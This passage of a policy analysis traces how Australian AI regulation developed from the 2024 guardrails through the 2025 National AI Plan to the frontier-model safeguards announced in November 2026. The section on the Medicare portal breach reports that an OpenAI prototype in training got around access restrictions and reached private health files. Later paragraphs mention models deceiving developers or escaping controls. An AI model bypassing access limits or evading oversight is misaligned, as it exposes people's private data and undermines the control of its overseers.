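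Some American states have since gone further. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). These laws bind developers directly, as the department wanted, but they apply only to large developers and do not impose ten duties on everyone who builds or uses a high-risk system. A country that took its rules from overseas in late 2026 would therefore have good reason to regulate the largest AI developers, but much less reason to adopt the 2024 guardrails as written.

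Taking rules from other countries is also difficult because those countries disagree. Davis and colleagues argued that the split between Europe and the United States left Australian companies with no single model to follow. Australians also cannot count on foreign rules to protect them. Meta let its European users opt out of having their data used to train its AI, but told the Australian Parliament that it had not offered Australians the same choice because no law required it to. Foreign laws also do not cover Australian companies that operate only in Australia. Still, both the institute and the department accepted that Australia should align with international approaches as far as possible, and the department wanted guardrails that would work alongside those of other countries. The disagreement was over which countries to follow and how soon.

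### The cost of waiting

Digital Rights Watch, a campaign group, attacked the pause two days after the interim report came out. Its *Productivity Commission promotes big tech’s regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025) argued that the Commission wanted to stop regulating just when Australians needed regulation most, and that American technology companies would take the gains while ordinary people bore the costs. This criticism overlooks the Commission's call for urgent reviews and action on their findings. The point about timing is fairer, since people would remain exposed to any gaps in the law in the meantime.

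The group also reported that 64 per cent of Australians want stronger AI regulation and that 83 per cent would be more willing to trust AI systems if assurances were in place. These figures depend heavily on the question. Davis and colleagues cited a poll for the Minderoo Foundation in which 61 per cent chose a balanced but firm approach that protects people while fostering innovation. When the pollsters removed that option, 64 per cent backed strict regulation, even at the expense of innovation and productivity. These results are good evidence that the public wants some protection, but they do not show that people prefer the guardrails to stronger general laws.

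The Human Technology Institute warned that a government without a plan ends up legislating in a crisis. It gave examples from cybersecurity, online safety and social media, including a 2019 law that penalises platforms for violent content. Laws written in haste tend to be worse. Parliament could pass such laws with or without a pause, but it is more likely to do so if the preparatory work has stopped.

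The institute also thought a comprehensive review of Australian law would be a "Herculean task" and unnecessary, so it proposed a quick review as a compromise while work on the guardrails continued. It preferred framework legislation with default definitions and rules that other laws could depart from where necessary. One default would presume that a person responsible for a decision made with AI is legally liable for the decision's effects, unless that person could show otherwise. This would help someone harmed by an opaque system without dictating how to build one, which answers part of the Commission's worry about rigid rules.

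Some who shared the Commission's preference for existing law still opposed the pause. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, told the Productivity Commission in September 2025 that it supported the gap analyses and the last-resort test, and did not want a comprehensive AI Act. But it wanted the government to keep working on the guardrails as a priority, with advice from experts in several disciplines, because the technology was changing and spreading so fast.

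The competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), was closer to the Productivity Commission's position. Its submission to the inquiry, *Harnessing data and digital technology interim report* (2025), supported comprehensive gap analyses and the last-resort test as ways to avoid unnecessary regulation. The submission's discussion of AI did not mention the pause. The ACCC had already found "small but significant" gaps in consumer law, and it wanted the government to fix gaps in existing laws "expeditiously".

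## What happened to the guardrails after the Commission's advice?

The government dropped the guardrails in December 2025, four months after the Commission asked it to pause them. In November 2026 it announced different binding rules for "frontier" developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. By then an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had broken into a government health website. The new rules still needed legislation in early December 2026.

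### A change of course

Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic, the minister behind the guardrails, after the May 2025 election. The Commission released its interim report that August, two weeks before the government's economic reform roundtable, a three-day meeting with business, unions and others. According to Information Age's *Australia Expected to Abandon Dedicated AI Laws* (2025), published the day before the roundtable opened, the government was already stepping back from AI legislation. Ayres promised an "Australian approach" that would balance existing laws with developments overseas. Greens senator David Shoebridge considered the retreat dangerous. If the article is right, the roundtable at most confirmed a decision that ministers were already moving towards.

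On 21 October the National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI, replaced the Voluntary AI Safety Standard with its *Guidance for AI Adoption*. The new guidance has six practices in place of the ten voluntary guardrails: deciding who is accountable, understanding the impacts, managing the risks, sharing essential information, testing and monitoring, and keeping humans in control. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), the centre also added editable policy templates and simplified its material for the smallest firms. The department had presented the 2024 standard as a preview of future law, but in the plan it presented the new guidance as practical help with adopting AI responsibly.

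### The National AI Plan

The government released the plan on 2 December 2025. The 37-page document does not mention the ten guardrails, the Voluntary AI Safety Standard or the Commission. Instead, the government committed to an approach in which "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". Agencies and regulators would remain responsible for AI harms in their own fields, and the government would make targeted changes to the law where it saw a need.

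The law firm Maddocks told clients in *The new national plan for Australia’s AI-enabled future* (2025) that the government had separately confirmed it would not proceed with the guardrails. The government said on its consultation page for the guardrails that feedback on the proposal had helped shape the plan, according to *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, a news article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The government thus officially acknowledged the influence of the people who responded to the consultation, who disagreed with one another.

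The plan looks much like sector-by-sector reform, the most cautious option the Department of Industry, Science and Resources offered in 2024, except that the plan did not require agencies to add guardrails to their own laws wherever they found gaps. An employer using a CV-screening tool, for example, faced no new AI-specific duties. The department acknowledged that AI hiring tools can be biased. In response, it called for consultation with workers and openness about how algorithms manage them, and promised an analysis of workplace relations rules.

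The plan also gave a role to a new AI Safety Institute, which ministers had announced in November. The Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* gave it the job of evaluating emerging AI capabilities and sharing information about them. Regulators would report gaps in the law to the institute. This arrangement was looser than the Commission's gap analyses, because the plan did not require agencies to start the missing reviews or publish what they found. The department also dropped a planned AI advisory body, telling Senator Jane Hume that it would rely on existing mechanisms, targeted consultations and the institute.

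On 1 April 2026, responding to a Senate inquiry into AI, the Australian Government (2026) repeated that existing laws were the foundation of its approach to AI. It had given the institute $29.8 million over four years to test frontier models and advise ministers, but said the institute "will not be a regulator".

### How much did the Commission influence the decision?

The timing suggests that the Commission's interim report had some influence. The government's retreat became public within two weeks of that report, and in its plan the government, like the Commission, preferred existing, technology-neutral law. The final report cannot have contributed, because it came out 17 days after the plan.

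But the government did not quite follow the Commission's advice. The Commission wanted a pause, then a second look at the guardrails for any harm that passed its last-resort test. The government abandoned them outright. It also did not adopt the test, writing that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary, which is a lower bar. The plan described a review of health care law as still under way, although the health department had published the final report in July. If the government had been working closely from the Commission's advice, it would probably have kept better track of the reviews.

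There were also other reasons to retreat:

- **The change of minister.** Husic had promoted the guardrails for more than a year. Ayres had less invested in them, and he took over three months before the Commission's intervention.
- **Industry opposition.** The AIIA and Westpac had both raised their objections in 2024.
- **Investment.** Between 2023 and 2025, companies announced data centre projects that could grow to more than $100 billion. The government wanted the plan to give global investors "confidence and certainty".
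- **Overseas policy.** Canada's bill had stalled. By December 2025 the EU was considering a delay to its high-risk rules, the Trump administration was exploring ways to stop American states from regulating AI, and South Korea's president had recommended rolling back some rules, according to IAPP.

Public opinion is unlikely to explain the decision to drop the guardrails. The University of Melbourne article *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* argued that the decision was out of step with what Australians wanted.

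The Commission's clearest contribution was probably an argument that others could repeat. *Australia to 'Accelerate' Broad Adoption of AI Under New National Plan*, a news report on the plan, linked pausing the guardrails to protecting a potential $116 billion boost to the economy. That estimate, from the Commission, did not measure the guardrails' effect, but a large number from an independent adviser is useful to a government that wants to change course.

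The Treasurer had asked the Commission for ways to raise productivity, so the advice and the decision may both have come from that priority. The Commission most plausibly strengthened a move away from mandatory guardrails that was already under way. Neither the plan nor the consultation page, as IAPP and Maddocks described it, indicates that the Commission's advice was decisive.

### The Australian Standards for AI

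In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese moved the coordination of AI policy into his own department. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, he announced an Office of AI, effective immediately, and promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI. He planned to seek state and territory leaders' agreement in August and bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the announcement a "significant policy pivot".

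Albanese's announcement was a shift towards legislation, but it did not revive the guardrails. The standards he described mainly concerned data centres and copyright. Large new data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of their grid connections and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. Artists and journalists would keep control over whether AI companies could train on their work, and at what price. He announced no duty to test high-risk systems or to let people challenge automated decisions.

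Albanese also ruled out legislating for "every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might miss out on investment. The Commission had made much the same argument. But he thought that dealing with AI issue by issue and sector by sector, as the government had been doing, was no longer adequate, whereas the Commission had wanted each agency to start with its own laws.

### The Medicare portal breach

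The breach had already happened when Albanese gave his speech, but OpenAI had not yet told the government. In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model still in training sought access to a portal where Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, publishes health statistics. It got around the restrictions and reached a section holding private files, according to the AFP report in The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI reported the breach in September by emailing a generic inbox that staff checked once a day.

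Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay in reporting matters more for regulation, because for about three months the company that built the model held information that the portal's owner needed. The delay supports the department's 2024 case for regulating developers directly.

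The government commissioned a rapid review of how Australia handles AI cyber breaches and released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November. The reviewers asked the government to consider requiring AI companies to report cyber incidents and "misaligned" behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what a system's developers or users intended. They also asked it to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), though this does not commit it to introducing criminal penalties.

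### The November announcement

On the same day, Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia and a new regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government. Xinhua reported that the regulator would be able to enforce significant penalties. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that companies would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

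This reversed part of the government's position within eight months. In April it had stressed that the AI Safety Institute would not regulate anyone, but now it wanted a regulator specifically for AI. These events fit the Human Technology Institute's warning about legislating in a crisis, although the government did commission a review before announcing the rules.

Later in November the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a committee of both houses of Parliament, delivered its final report with more than 40 non-binding recommendations. It backed an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had already promised, and called for a dedicated parliamentary committee to keep monitoring the technology. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee also recommended a way to enforce payment to creators whose work trains AI models, and earlier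 consultation with staff before employers introduce AI at work.

Of the measures in this table, only the privacy change is law:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guidance for AI Adoption | Published and voluntary |
| AI Safety Institute | Funded, with no regulatory powers |
| Privacy Act rules on automated decisions | Law, taking effect on 10 December 2026 |
| Legal framework for automated decisions in government services | In development |
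| Australian Standards for AI | Announced, with a bill planned for early 2027 |
| Frontier safeguards and safety regulator | Announced, awaiting legislation |
| Joint committee's recommendations | With the government for consideration |

### How the new measures compare with the guardrails

The November measures share some duties with the 2024 guardrails, but they would apply to far fewer organisations.

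| Duty | 2024 guardrails | November 2026 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and all general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Testing | Developers test before release. Testing and monitoring continue afterwards. | Companies assess risks and open their models to independent evaluation. |
| Outside assessment | Possible. The department left open who would carry out the conformity assessment. | Required |
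| Incident reporting | No guardrail specifically about reporting incidents to the government | Rapid notification of the government |
| Security | Protection of the system and management of its data | Controls at every stage of development and deployment |
| People affected by AI decisions | Human oversight, notice and a way to challenge the result | No equivalent announced |

The new measures are stricter than the old ones on outside assessment and incident reporting. In 2024 the department worried that there might be too few assessors. That should matter less with only a few frontier companies to assess instead of every maker of high-risk software, though evaluating a frontier model takes rarer skills. The law will also have to set a deadline for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days and New York will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers.

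Even if Parliament had passed the guardrails, they might not have prevented the June breach. Most of a developer's duties applied to systems on the market or on their way to it, and OpenAI's model was a prototype in training. The most relevant duty was to disclose large training runs. From that disclosure, the government might have learned that the model existed, but not what it had done. Security controls that begin during development address the problem more directly, if an Australian regulator can enforce them against companies that train their models overseas.

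The new measures do much less for the job applicant, because neither a retailer that buys a CV-screening tool nor the typical firm that sells one is a frontier AI company. If the tool runs on a frontier model, an independent evaluation might find general problems with that model, but it would not show how the tool ranks the retailer's applicants.

The privacy change, which Parliament passed in 2024, helps the applicant a little more. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies what kinds of substantially automated decisions they make that affect people's rights or interests, and what personal information they use. Maddocks gave recruitment as an example. This overlaps with the guardrail on informing people, and it works as the Commission prefers, through an existing law that applies to any automated decision. But an applicant cannot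 learn from a general statement in a privacy policy how a program assessed her, and the statement gives her no way to contest the assessment.

### The last-resort test

The Commission does not appear to have commented publicly on the November measures. The first step in its test is to check whether existing frameworks or a technology-neutral rule could be enough, and some of the measures do better on this test than others.

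**Independent evaluation** has the strongest case. The danger comes from what a model can do, but general laws against hacking or fraud apply only after someone has used that ability. It is hard to write a technology-neutral rule that requires a company to open its model to outside testing beforehand. The Commission had already accepted a similar rule in the design standards for imported cars.

A general law could require the reporting of some AI incidents, but not all. Parliament could require anyone whose software breaks into another organisation's computers to tell the owner promptly, whether or not the software uses AI. That rule would have covered the Medicare breach, so the Commission would have grounds to prefer it. It would not cover a model that deceives its developers or evades their controls without breaking into anything. Reporting that behaviour would require a rule written for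 AI, and the government would have to define misalignment clearly enough for companies to know when they must report it.

Security controls are the hardest to justify on this test. Australia already regulates the security of critical infrastructure, so the Commission would first ask whether the government could extend those rules to frontier developers. A separate regime makes more sense if the controls must prevent a model from escaping as well as keep intruders out.

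The Commission could also object that the rapid review examined only how Australia handles AI cyber breaches after a single incident, which is narrower than a full review of whether existing law deals with the risks of frontier models. Its objections to the cost of the 2024 guardrails are weaker here, because the new duties would fall on a small number of large developers, some of which already face similar rules in California. A small business using a chatbot would have no new paperwork.
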